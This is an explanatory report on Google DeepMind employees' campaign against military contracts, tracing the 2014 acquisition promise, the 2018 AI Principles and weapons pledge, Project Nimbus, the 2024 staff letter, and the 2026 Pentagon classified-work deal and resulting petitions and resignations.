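# Google DeepMind Staff Opposition to Military Contracts: The 2024 Letter and the Union Drive

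## What DeepMind and Google promised about military use, 2014 to 2023

Since 2024, employees of Google DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory, have campaigned to stop the company from selling their technology to armed forces. Nearly 200 of them signed an internal letter that May, and staff in London have since turned to trade unions. The employees say Google is breaking its promises about military use, while Google says it works with governments responsibly and under published rules.

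The oldest of those promises dates from DeepMind's sale to Google. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do any intellectual task a person can. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million. Hassabis continued to run it until 2026, when he moved to a chairman role, according to Fortune (2026).

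DeepMind did not have to sell, because it had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843. Hassabis wanted Google's money and computing power without losing control of the work, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating terms.

### The promise made at the sale

One of those terms concerned military use. The closest thing to a public text is a remark by Hassabis that, under the acquisition agreement, "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes." *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by Alex Turner, quotes the remark. Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026 in protest at its dealings with the Pentagon, is a party to the dispute, but he is quoting Hassabis's own words.

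Other accounts vary the second half of the phrase. In its August 2024 report on the staff letter, TIME said the founders had extracted a promise against "military or surveillance purposes", and press reports in 2018 used the same two terms. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) has "military or weapons purposes". The wording affects what the promise covers, because a ban on intelligence purposes would keep the technology from a spy agency even for translating documents. A ban on surveillance would also reach police forces, while a ban on weapons adds very little to a ban on military use. Every version excludes all military use, including uses that harm nobody.

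There is little serious doubt that Google made some promise of this kind. In the 2025 interview, Perrigo put it to Hassabis that he had signed a contract barring Google from military use of DeepMind's technology, and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis said he had not and spoke of a more dangerous world, but he did not dispute that the contract had existed. ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* offers vaguer support from Google's side, citing Alan Eustace, a former Google senior vice-president, for the view that Hassabis accepted the sale on the understanding that DeepMind would develop AI ethically.

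It is much less clear whether anyone could have enforced the promise. Neither company has published the agreement, and none of these accounts mentions a penalty, an expiry date or a person with the right to sue. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Here the parties were Google and DeepMind's sellers, and once the sale closed, Google owned the company whose technology the promise protected. The founders may have kept some right to sue as sellers, but they would have been suing their own employer. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that staff who joined later had any right to enforce the promise.

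### The ethics board and the bid for autonomy

The founders tried to set up a body to uphold their terms. Hodson reported that in the year before the acquisition, DeepMind and Google signed a separate contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London had drafted. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if the company ever built any. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that this gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of its most valuable technology, and another source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

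This is the strongest claim anyone has made for DeepMind's legal protection, and it rests on one anonymous source. The claim is also about AGI, and Hodson's description doesn't give the board a say over the sale of ordinary software to a defence ministry. Even if the agreement was as solid as the source believed, it may not have helped with the issue that later divided the staff from the company.

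DeepMind never disclosed the board's members. At a press conference in January 2016, Hassabis said that the company had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well". TIME reported that it met only once, reportedly for an informal session in 2015, and was soon replaced by a company-wide policy, Google's AI Principles. This is hard to reconcile with Hodson's 2019 description of a board with real powers. Both accounts may be right, since a board whose authority covered a technology that did not yet exist would have had little reason to meet.

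In October 2017 the company also opened a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society. DeepMind (2017) announced it with the premise that all AI applications should remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons. The unit's job was to study the effects of AI on society, not to approve or refuse customers.

Outside oversight of DeepMind's work could end when Google reorganised, as happened with its health business. Suleyman had set up an independent panel of figures from British health care and technology to review the health work because it involved patients' records. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division and moved DeepMind's main health product into it, and the panel ended with the transfer. Hodson saw the new division as a warning about how long DeepMind could stay independent.

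The founders' last known attempt at a structural safeguard failed in late April 2021, when Alphabet, Google's parent company, called off talks about giving DeepMind greater independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, says the options the founders proposed included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. From then on, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

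Alphabet had an obvious reason to refuse. DeepMind had lost £282 million in 2017 alone, by Hodson's figures, and a parent company that covers such losses will want a say in what the money produces. Hassabis seems to have stopped believing in formal guarantees. Turner quotes him telling his biographer that he had at first wanted to secure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning without having to rely on anyone's goodwill. He later decided to put the effort "into creating real trust" and to be included when safety questions came up. That is a reasonable strategy for someone whose talent the company badly needs, but it protects the original terms only while he has influence and wants to use it to defend them.

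In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) presented the merger as an effort to keep from falling behind competitors. The merger also made the scope of the 2014 promise unclear. Hassabis's wording covered technology "coming out of DeepMind", which had been fairly clear while DeepMind was separate. After the merger, former Brain researchers, whom the promise had never covered, were building the same models as DeepMind's original staff. The promise can be read as extending to everything the merged unit makes or as having lapsed with the company it described, and no public text settles which reading is correct.

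TIME reported that Google nevertheless bundled DeepMind technology into its cloud software and sold it to governments and militaries, including Israel's under a contract called Project Nimbus. "I do think this isn't really our decision any more," a DeepMind employee told the magazine in April 2024.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

The 2014 promise also left Google free to do military work with technology from elsewhere in the company. By 2018, well before the merger, Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage to help choose targets. DeepMind executives made it known that they completely opposed military and surveillance work, and some of their staff joined the protests against the contract. Across Google, about 4,000 employees, by the usual count, signed a petition, and several resigned. Management at first stood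 firm but later decided not to renew the contract. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes the episode as the high point of employees' power over such decisions.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the AI Principles in June 2018, in the wake of that revolt. Most of the document set out general aims. The part that staff would later appeal to was a list of four kinds of application that Google said it would not design or deploy:

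- technologies likely to cause "overall harm";
- weapons, or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly ...";
- surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Under the item on overall harm, Google could still pursue a technology that carried a material risk of harm if it concluded "that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". No outside body checked that judgment. The item on weapons had no such exception and excluded anything that met its definition.

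Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The 2018 list prohibited weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, but it never barred Google from having military customers. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), reporting on Google's removal of the list in February 2025, nonetheless described the deleted section as one that "prohibited military use".

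There is a fair case for a rule about applications, because armed forces run hospitals, payrolls and rescue helicopters as well as bombers, and a supplier can help with those while refusing to build weapons. But the rule works best for purpose-built products. Injury is not the principal purpose of a cloud server or a general language model, so a supplier could sell either to an air force and stay within the definition, whatever the air force then did with it. Irina Raicu, an ethicist whose comment appears in Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), noticed this problem within days. She observed that Google had acknowledged its AI might be repurposed by others, "even by the military", which left open what responsibilities a developer has to the world after releasing a product.

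The list might not have ruled out Project Maven. Software that identifies vehicles in drone footage does not injure anyone by itself, and Google could have argued that its principal purpose was analysis. An opponent would have pointed to the words "directly facilitate" and to the footage's role in targeting. The text supports either reading, and only Google had the authority to choose between them.

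### The pledge against autonomous weapons

DeepMind went further than its parent company on lethal autonomous weapons. It signed a pledge published in July 2018 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons, which the pledge describes as selecting and engaging targets "without human intervention". Hassabis also signed as an individual, as did Jeff Dean, who then oversaw Google's AI work.

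The pledge argued on moral grounds that nobody should let a machine decide to take a human life, because others, or no one, would then be to blame. It also made the practical argument that such weapons would be dangerously destabilising for every country. The signatories called on governments to pass laws against them and promised to hold themselves to that standard until such laws existed.

Much military AI falls outside the pledge, including surveillance, intelligence analysis and logistics. A weapon also does not count as autonomous under the pledge if software proposes the target and an officer approves the strike, however little time the officer spends on the decision. The signatories did not create any way to check on one another.

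The pledge does not define "support". Turner argues that a company supports autonomous weapons when it sells a general-purpose model to a military that wants them, without keeping the power to forbid that use. On a narrower reading, the company would have to contribute to an actual weapon, so selling a general-purpose model would not break the pledge. Turner's reading seems closer to the pledge's spirit, since the signatories separately promised not to "participate", and "support" must add something to that.

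### How the three commitments differ

There were three commitments, made by different parties and with different terms, but both sides tend to speak of Google's or DeepMind's "principles" as if there were one set.

| | Acquisition promise, 2014 | AI Principles, June 2018 | Weapons pledge, July 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Google, to DeepMind's sellers | Google | DeepMind, and individuals including Hassabis and Dean |
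| What it excluded | Military use of DeepMind's technology, and intelligence or surveillance use (accounts differ) | Four kinds of application, among them weapons and some surveillance | Taking part in or supporting lethal autonomous weapons |
| What it left open | Military use of Google's other technology | Military customers for other purposes | Weapons under human control, and all surveillance |
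| Who could change it | Presumably the parties, one of which came to own the other | Google alone, at any time | Nobody on a signatory's behalf; each could keep it or renounce it |
| Is the text public? | No | Yes | Yes |

An air force might rent a Google DeepMind model to sort drone footage and suggest targets, with an officer approving every strike. This would clearly breach the 2014 agreement as Hassabis described it, provided the model still counts as DeepMind's technology. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the 2018 AI Principles allow it, and Google would decide. The weapons pledge does not forbid it.

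## The letter of May 2024 and Google's answer

In May 2021 Google announced that it had joined Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government and military. The contract gives Israeli public bodies storage, processing power and software from data centres inside the country. Google's services range from video calls to AI tools that pick out objects in images and video. Training materials leaked in 2022 also listed face detection and "sentiment analysis", which tries to infer emotion (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*).

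Sundar Pichai has described Nimbus as a tender from Israel's finance ministry. That is correct but omits the defence ministry and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), which the finance ministry's own description, quoted by KQED, names as partners. The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* describes internal files in which Google forecast $525 million from the defence ministry between 2021 and 2028, against $208 million from the rest of the central government.

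In early April 2024 a Google spokesperson described the customers as ministries "such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education". Days later, TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* revealed a draft contract dated 27 March. The defence ministry already had its own "landing zone", a secure entry point to Google Cloud, and wanted to open it to more units. Google was charging over $1 million for a year of consulting on the expansion. Neither side had signed the copy TIME saw, although a Google employee had noted on it that they would sign offline. The draft did not specify any military application, and TIME found no evidence that the ministry was using Google Cloud to choose targets. Google left the list of civilian ministries out of its statements in May and August 2024.

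### How a DeepMind model reaches an army

DeepMind develops Google's main AI models, including the Gemini family. Google Cloud, a separate division with its own chief executive, sells access to them through a platform called Vertex AI. *Gemini, Google's most capable model, is now available on Vertex AI* (Gokturk, December 2023) announced that customers could choose Gemini Pro from more than 130 models, connect it to their own data and tune its behaviour. The customer's software sends the model a request and gets back an answer, and a defence ministry with a Cloud account can use the same service as a bank.

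Google Cloud has described two separate review processes, one for products built with advanced technologies and one for early-stage deals involving custom work beyond its generally available products. A customer who buys a generally available model would therefore seem to fall outside the deal review. DeepMind's researchers may never learn who the customer is. Sofia Liguori, an engineer, told Breese she had known "nothing" about Nimbus when she joined the lab in May 2023.

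Google Cloud can't see much of what its customers do either, partly by design. Gokturk promised customers "sole control of their data", including encryption keys that they manage themselves. Hospitals, for example, need this privacy to store patient records, but it also makes misuse hard to detect. Google logs some prompts, the instructions customers give a model, to look for abuse. But the rules Google Cloud published in 2025 exempted customers who paid by invoice, and its 2026 rules exempt those with a negotiated master agreement. Large institutions commonly buy on such terms.

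The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes an internal report, written before Google won the contract, which warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software. Google also could not restrict what kinds of information the defence ministry or the security service moved onto its cloud.

### The letter and the reply

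In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against Nimbus at its offices in New York and California. The DeepMind staff who objected wrote a letter instead of holding a sit-in. Nearly 200 people, about 5% of the lab's staff, signed the letter, which was dated 16 May. Some who agreed with it may have been unwilling to sign a month after the dismissals.

The signatories wrote that they were concerned by reports of Google's contracts with military organisations. They named no army and said the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". But the reports they linked to were all about Israel. One was TIME's story about its defence ministry, and others alleged that its military used AI for mass surveillance and to select bombing targets in Gaza.

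They also linked to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024), published two weeks earlier. It described a rule covering two state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, whose missiles and drones Israel has used in Gaza. If either firm needed cloud services, it had to buy them from the Nimbus suppliers, Google and Amazon, but the rule did not specify which supplier or what services. Rafael had said in 2023 that it was moving some unclassified work to Amazon. The rule made Google an approved supplier to both firms, but it did not prove that Google was supplying either.

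The signatories had three demands for DeepMind's leaders:

- investigate the allegations that militaries and weapons manufacturers were Google Cloud users;
- end military users' access to DeepMind technology;
- create a governance body to keep military clients from using it in future.

Such a body would have had a say over ordinary customers, which the founders' ethics board apparently never had.

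A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company complied with its AI Principles. The spokesperson said Nimbus was for ministries that agreed to Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work was not "directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military computing "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, answered the letter at a town hall in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms legally bound Cloud customers. She added that she had joined and stayed because of Google's record on responsible AI.

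The signatories had already objected in the letter to Google's standard line on Nimbus, writing that it "does not deny the allegations that its technology enables any form of violence". One signatory called the line "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser". They had a point, because saying that a contract is not "directed at" certain work describes what the supplier intends and leaves open what the customer does. The wording also allows for military work unrelated to weapons or intelligence. Ibrahim's assurance covered only DeepMind's own conduct, and she relied on the terms to cover customers' conduct.

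Still, internal files that The Intercept obtained give Google's statement some support. They indicate that Nimbus would carry only unclassified work for the defence ministry and the security service, and that classified work would go to a separate contract, code-named Natrolite. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its involvement in Natrolite.

Google had met none of the letter's demands by August 2024, according to four people with knowledge of the matter who spoke to TIME. One said the staff had "received no meaningful response from leadership". That summer, a separate group of more than 100 Google employees wrote to managers and the company's human rights team, asking for a review of Google's work with the Israeli military. Google ignored them too, according to an employee quoted anonymously in The Washington Post's *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel's military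 after Hamas attack*.

### Do the terms of use restrain an army?

Google's answer depended heavily on its acceptable use policy, which TIME summarised as forbidding violence that can cause death, serious harm or injury. The clause is narrower than that. The version in force at the time (Google Cloud, 2023) barred customers from using the service to "engage in, promote or encourage illegal activity", and gave such violence as an example of illegal activity. On the natural reading, a lawful air strike does not breach the policy. The policy also forbade violating other people's legal rights and using the service for "invasive" purposes, but it contained no general ban on military use or weapons. The version online in June 2026 had the same violence clause.

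It is also unclear how far the policy binds Israel. In October 2024 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, assured employees that everything on the public cloud was subject to Google's policy and terms. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reported that, under an Israeli contract document, only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply, which Israel's finance ministry keeps confidential. Google's spokesperson replied that the company had been clear about the policies governing Nimbus and that "nothing has changed", but declined to discuss the adjusted terms.

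The New York Times' account is more favourable to Google. In the files its reporters reviewed, Israel accepted that Google could suspend customers who broke its terms of service and acceptable use policy. A finance ministry lawyer said in 2021 that the tender did not let the company end its service to the government. Both accounts could be accurate, because suspending one customer is different from ending the whole service. The right to suspend would still be hard to use. Google would first have to discover a breach, and according to a later internal report seen by The Intercept, any conflict between Google's terms and Israel's requirements would be settled in the customer's favour.

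### Did the contracts break the AI Principles?

The signatories wrote that "any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing" went against Google's mission statement and AI Principles. This overstates the principles, since Google had reserved the right to do other kinds of military work. The demand to cut off every military user is much closer to the promise made when Google bought DeepMind than to the principles.

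The narrower claim that these particular contracts broke the rules depends on what Google did. Building a weapon would plainly have broken them, but there is no public evidence that Google built one for Israel. The clauses on weapons and international law mostly concern a technology's purpose, so they hardly restrict selling general-purpose computing to an army. The weapons clause also covers a technology's "implementation", so it might have applied to a system that Google had set up to find targets. Without evidence of such a system, the text allowed the sale.

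Google's consulting for the defence ministry is a harder case. The principles committed the company to considering whether it was "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions". Helping a ministry design its cloud system is closer to integration than simply renting it a server. The consulting therefore called for more scrutiny, but the principles did not forbid it.

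The surveillance clause gave the signatories a stronger argument because it does not mention purpose. If the Israeli military was running mass surveillance of Palestinians on Google's cloud, the staff could argue that Google had deployed the technology, and Google could answer that its customer had. Either way, someone had to find out what was running there, and the staff had asked for that investigation.

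Their case is strongest on Google's failure to check. The clause on "overall harm" required Google to "incorporate appropriate safety constraints" where there was a material risk of harm. Google also promised to evaluate likely uses and work to limit abusive ones. Before the contract, its advisers had warned that the services could facilitate human rights violations, including in the West Bank. The New York Times reported that consultants from Business for Social Responsibility recommended withholding AI from Israel's military, checking that customers used the services as intended, and writing the AI Principles into the contract. Google had withheld AI from sensitive customers in other countries but not in Israel, and the Israeli government did not add the principles to the contract.

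Google says its review of such contracts included compliance with the principles. It could also call its right to suspend customers a safety constraint, but that constraint is weak because the company can see so little of the conduct that would justify suspension. Most of this evidence became public only in December 2024 and May 2025, so the signatories could not have cited it.

### What has come out since

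Documents that The Washington Post obtained show that Google staff worked directly with Israel's military, the IDF. In the weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, a Cloud employee pressed colleagues to grant the defence ministry's requests for more access to Vertex, warning that the military might otherwise turn to Amazon. Staff made more requests for the IDF in 2024, including one in November for access to Gemini because the IDF wanted to build an assistant to process documents and audio. Google declined to comment on the report. The documents do not show what the military did with the tools, which can also automate office work unrelated to combat.

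Israeli officials have been more forthcoming. Gaby Portnoy, head of the National Cyber Directorate, told a conference in early 2024 that thanks to Nimbus "phenomenal things are happening during the fighting". According to EFF, a digital-rights group, the commander of the army's computing unit also confirmed that it had used civilian companies' cloud and AI services, in a presentation that carried the logos of Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft. Neither official tied a Google model to a particular operation.

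The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes the most specific allegation about Gemini, which a former Google employee made in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the complaint, in July 2024, a month after Ibrahim's town hall answer, someone with an IDF email address asked Google for help making Gemini more reliable at spotting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The person's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company that the complainant calls an IDF contractor. Google's support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests before the customer reported that the problem had resolved itself. The task closely resembles the analysis of drone footage in Project Maven.

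Google said it had answered a general question with standard help-desk information. It argued that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, which made any meaningful use impossible. The low spending suggests a trial rather than a large military system, but it does not show that the trial was harmless. The Post noted that another Google service, which tracks objects in video, costs 15 cents a minute after the first 1,000 minutes, which are free. At that price, $200 would cover about 22 hours of footage beyond the free minutes. The complainant also linked the work to operations in Gaza, but cited no specific evidence.

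Microsoft's experience suggests that a cloud company can do more once it has a specific allegation to investigate. After the Guardian reported in August 2025 that Israel was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, the company investigated, and in September it cut a defence ministry unit off from some services. Microsoft is not a Nimbus supplier, however, so Google might not be as free to act.

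Much less is known about Israel's military use of DeepMind's own models than about its use of Google Cloud as a whole, and no published document shows a DeepMind model selecting a target. Gemini did not go on general sale through Vertex until December 2023, so the ministry's first wartime requests probably concerned other models. It is not public whether the IDF got the Gemini access requested in November 2024, or what it built if it did. Israel's military developed its best-known targeting system, Habsora, in-house, and the Post could not establish whether the system used commercial cloud services.

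## Google drops its weapons pledge and signs with the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue from its *AI Principles*. The document had set out seven objectives followed by these four exclusions, which dated from 2018. The list had ended with a warning that it "may evolve".

Google's revised *AI Principles* have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They mention neither weapons nor surveillance. Google still promises to deploy AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", which is close to the wording of its first objective in 2018. Its commitment to international law and human rights remains but is weaker. Google used to rule out any technology whose purpose contravened them, but now promises oversight and due diligence "to align with"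 them, as well as with "user goals" and "social responsibility".

Google's 2018 list ruled out writing guidance software for a missile, even for a friendly government with a good cause. The revised text allows Google to do so if it decides that the benefits are large enough.

Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, gave their reasons in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that the G7 and other bodies had since published their own frameworks. They described a global competition in which "democracies should lead", and wanted companies and governments with democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". They didn't mention the deleted promises. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the post.

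These are reasons to work with democratic governments on defence, which the 2018 list already allowed, but they don't explain why Google needed to be free to build weapons. Hassabis didn't explain this either when he spoke to Axios ten days later. He said Google should work on defence against cyber and biological attacks, which the list hadn't forbidden. He also said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, although "some countries are building them". Google could have kept a ban on those weapons and dropped the rest.

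His argument about the spread of the technology was better. Once anyone can download a capable model, one supplier's refusal to sell a similar one prevents very little. But this applies to general-purpose models, and much less to a weapon Google would build to order.

In April 2025 Hassabis told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental thing had always been to weigh benefits against harms, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there". Both versions do contain the weighing test, but the earlier one also contained four exclusions and the later one has none, so the principles had changed. Turner, who pointed out the discrepancy in an internal channel, says many colleagues were disappointed. He argues that a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it when the benefits look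 large. Hassabis had also told Axios that Google's "values" and "intent" were the same. That claim is easier to defend, because a company can lift its own ban on something without yet intending to do it.

### The Pentagon agreement

Google was already a substantial supplier to the Pentagon. It had won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract in December 2022. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service that runs on Gemini, and in March 2026 Google supplied Gemini agents for the department's three million personnel. All the Gemini work was on unclassified systems, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. The Pentagon plans missions, analyses intelligence and selects targets on separate classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet.

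Woo reported in *Google and Pentagon Discuss Classified AI Deal as Company Rebuilds Military Ties* that the two sides were negotiating over those networks too. They signed a deal at 4 p.m. on 27 April 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Google called the deal an amendment to an existing contract, which the Financial Times valued at $200 million in *Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract*.

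Neither side has published the contract. Most of what is known about its wording comes from The Information, a technology news site. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) noted that the first report relied on a single anonymous source, and Reuters could not verify that report, according to a story in The Jerusalem Post. Other sources, including a Pentagon official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), have since backed up parts of it. The provision on safety filters has the least support. Both Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) and The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* attribute it to The Information.

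| Reported term | Who has reported or confirmed it |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the AI for "any lawful government purpose" | The Information; a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner |
| Google has no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions | The Information; people familiar with the terms told the Financial Times that Google has no veto |
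| Google will help adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request | The Information |
| Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are things the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" without appropriate human oversight and control | The Information; people familiar with the terms gave the Financial Times the "not intended for" part |
| The Pentagon gets access to Google's commercial models through an API, an interface that lets its own software query them | Google, on the record |

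### Why "should not" is weaker than "may not"

A ban in a contract can be useful even when it only repeats the law, because the supplier can seek a remedy, such as ending the deal, if the customer breaks it. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that OpenAI, which has its own Pentagon contract, could not normally sue over a violation of other people's constitutional rights but could complain of a breach of its own agreement. OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract.

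The reported sentence in Google's contract doesn't seem to contain such a promise. The Decoder reported that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said "should not be used for" means a use would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract.

For example, US agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers, and legal experts told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that feeding it to an AI system can amount to mass surveillance of Americans and still be lawful. If the Pentagon used Gemini for this, the use would fall within "any lawful government purpose". Google could object that it never intended this use, but it could not veto it. On Bullock's reading, Google would have to remove any Gemini safeguards that got in the way. Google might never learn of the use, because it can't see what the Pentagon asks the model on a classified network.

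The statement of intent is also vague. In the fullest quotation, from eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, autonomous weapons include "target selection", which is broader than firing. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, noted that "appropriate human oversight" need not put a person between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The same qualification can be read as applying to surveillance, which would make mass surveillance acceptable if a person supervised it. The word "domestic" leaves out everyone outside the United States, including DeepMind's staff in London.

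OpenAI seems to have got better terms. It says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Bullock thought its contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but warned that other parts might undermine it.

The word "lawful" limits what the Pentagon can do with Gemini, although the government will usually be the first to judge what is lawful. Defence officials say they don't want mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but they object to a private company having the final say. Voters can remove a government but not Google's management, which is a good argument against a company veto, but not against limits that the government agrees to in writing.

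### Google's case for the deal

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended military work in a memo to staff the day after the signing. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days", and that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies. Google had already done classified work on cyber security, diplomatic translation and veterans' health care. Walker agreed that Google's tools were "not appropriate" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. He said Google would support military uses in line with other major AI labs' approaches, and that every government could already use open-source AI for national security.

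A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that supplying "commercial models" through an API on "industry-standard" terms was a responsible way to support national security. The examples were again mostly unthreatening, such as logistics, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure.

This argument has some merit. The 2018 list did not prohibit an army from using Gemini to translate documents or schedule repairs, and some of this work has to be classified. A company that refused all classified work could not help defend military networks. The point about open-source models is weaker. Hassabis had told Perrigo that they were "maybe not quite as good" as the best proprietary ones, so the Pentagon presumably gains something by buying Gemini.

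An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that there were "huge risks" in selling even a standard product, because Google had not trained or evaluated its general-purpose models for surveillance or weapons. In May 2026, he considered models like Gemini too large and slow to run on board a drone. He worried most about the precedent, because the same permissive terms might later apply to far more capable systems.

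The best evidence that Google still has limits is its withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop software that lets commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. The software would turn a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions for the drones. Google had advanced in the contest, but told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was pulling out. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

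So the review could still stop a military project a year after Google deleted its ban on weapons, and even Turner gives Google credit for this. The decision also fits the February 2025 post, in which Hassabis and Manyika said Google would consider whether a customer wanted custom research or a widely available product. But reviewers could judge the drone contest because they knew what the technology was for. Under the Pentagon agreement, they had to approve "any lawful government purpose" in advance, so they couldn't weigh the benefits and harms of uses they didn't know about.

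### Petitions, a counterproposal and resignations

The staff campaign began two months before the signing, while the Pentagon was demanding that the AI company Anthropic drop its contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In late February Turner and a few friends gathered about 250 signatures from staff at DeepMind and Google's research division for a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini. They asked him to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. Dean had publicly criticised mass surveillance, and in March he signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

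Turner also wrote a counterproposal in his own time. The 25-page document included contract language allowing uses such as missile defence but forbidding autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people. It also proposed a seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist and including two members from Google Cloud, to advise on contracts. The body could delay a deal by no more than ten days, and managers could overrule it, but AI staff would receive a yearly report showing when managers had done so.

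Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. According to Turner, Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, who passed Turner on to more junior colleagues and never gave him an assessment. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms, but they would have given Google a definite position from which to walk away.

On the morning of 27 April, staff published an open letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. "These systems can centralize power" and "they do make mistakes", they wrote in a passage quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They argued that on classified networks harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work went too far.

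Press reports that week variously gave the number of signatures as more than 560, 580 or 600, probably because people were still signing. By 4 May the letter had about a thousand signatures, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan. The first 580 signatories included more than 20 directors and vice-presidents. A third of the signatories asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation.

Google signed the agreement within hours of the letter's publication. Turner learned of it at 11:45 that night from a Signal group chat. Walker's memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement, the anonymous researcher said, and many staff still hadn't heard of it a week later. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, wrote publicly that he was "speechless" and called the deal shameful, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump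 Pentagon AI Deal*.

Turner left on 9 June without another job. He knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Turner called on everyone at Google who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge either to explain how they could stay, to renounce the pledge, or to quit.

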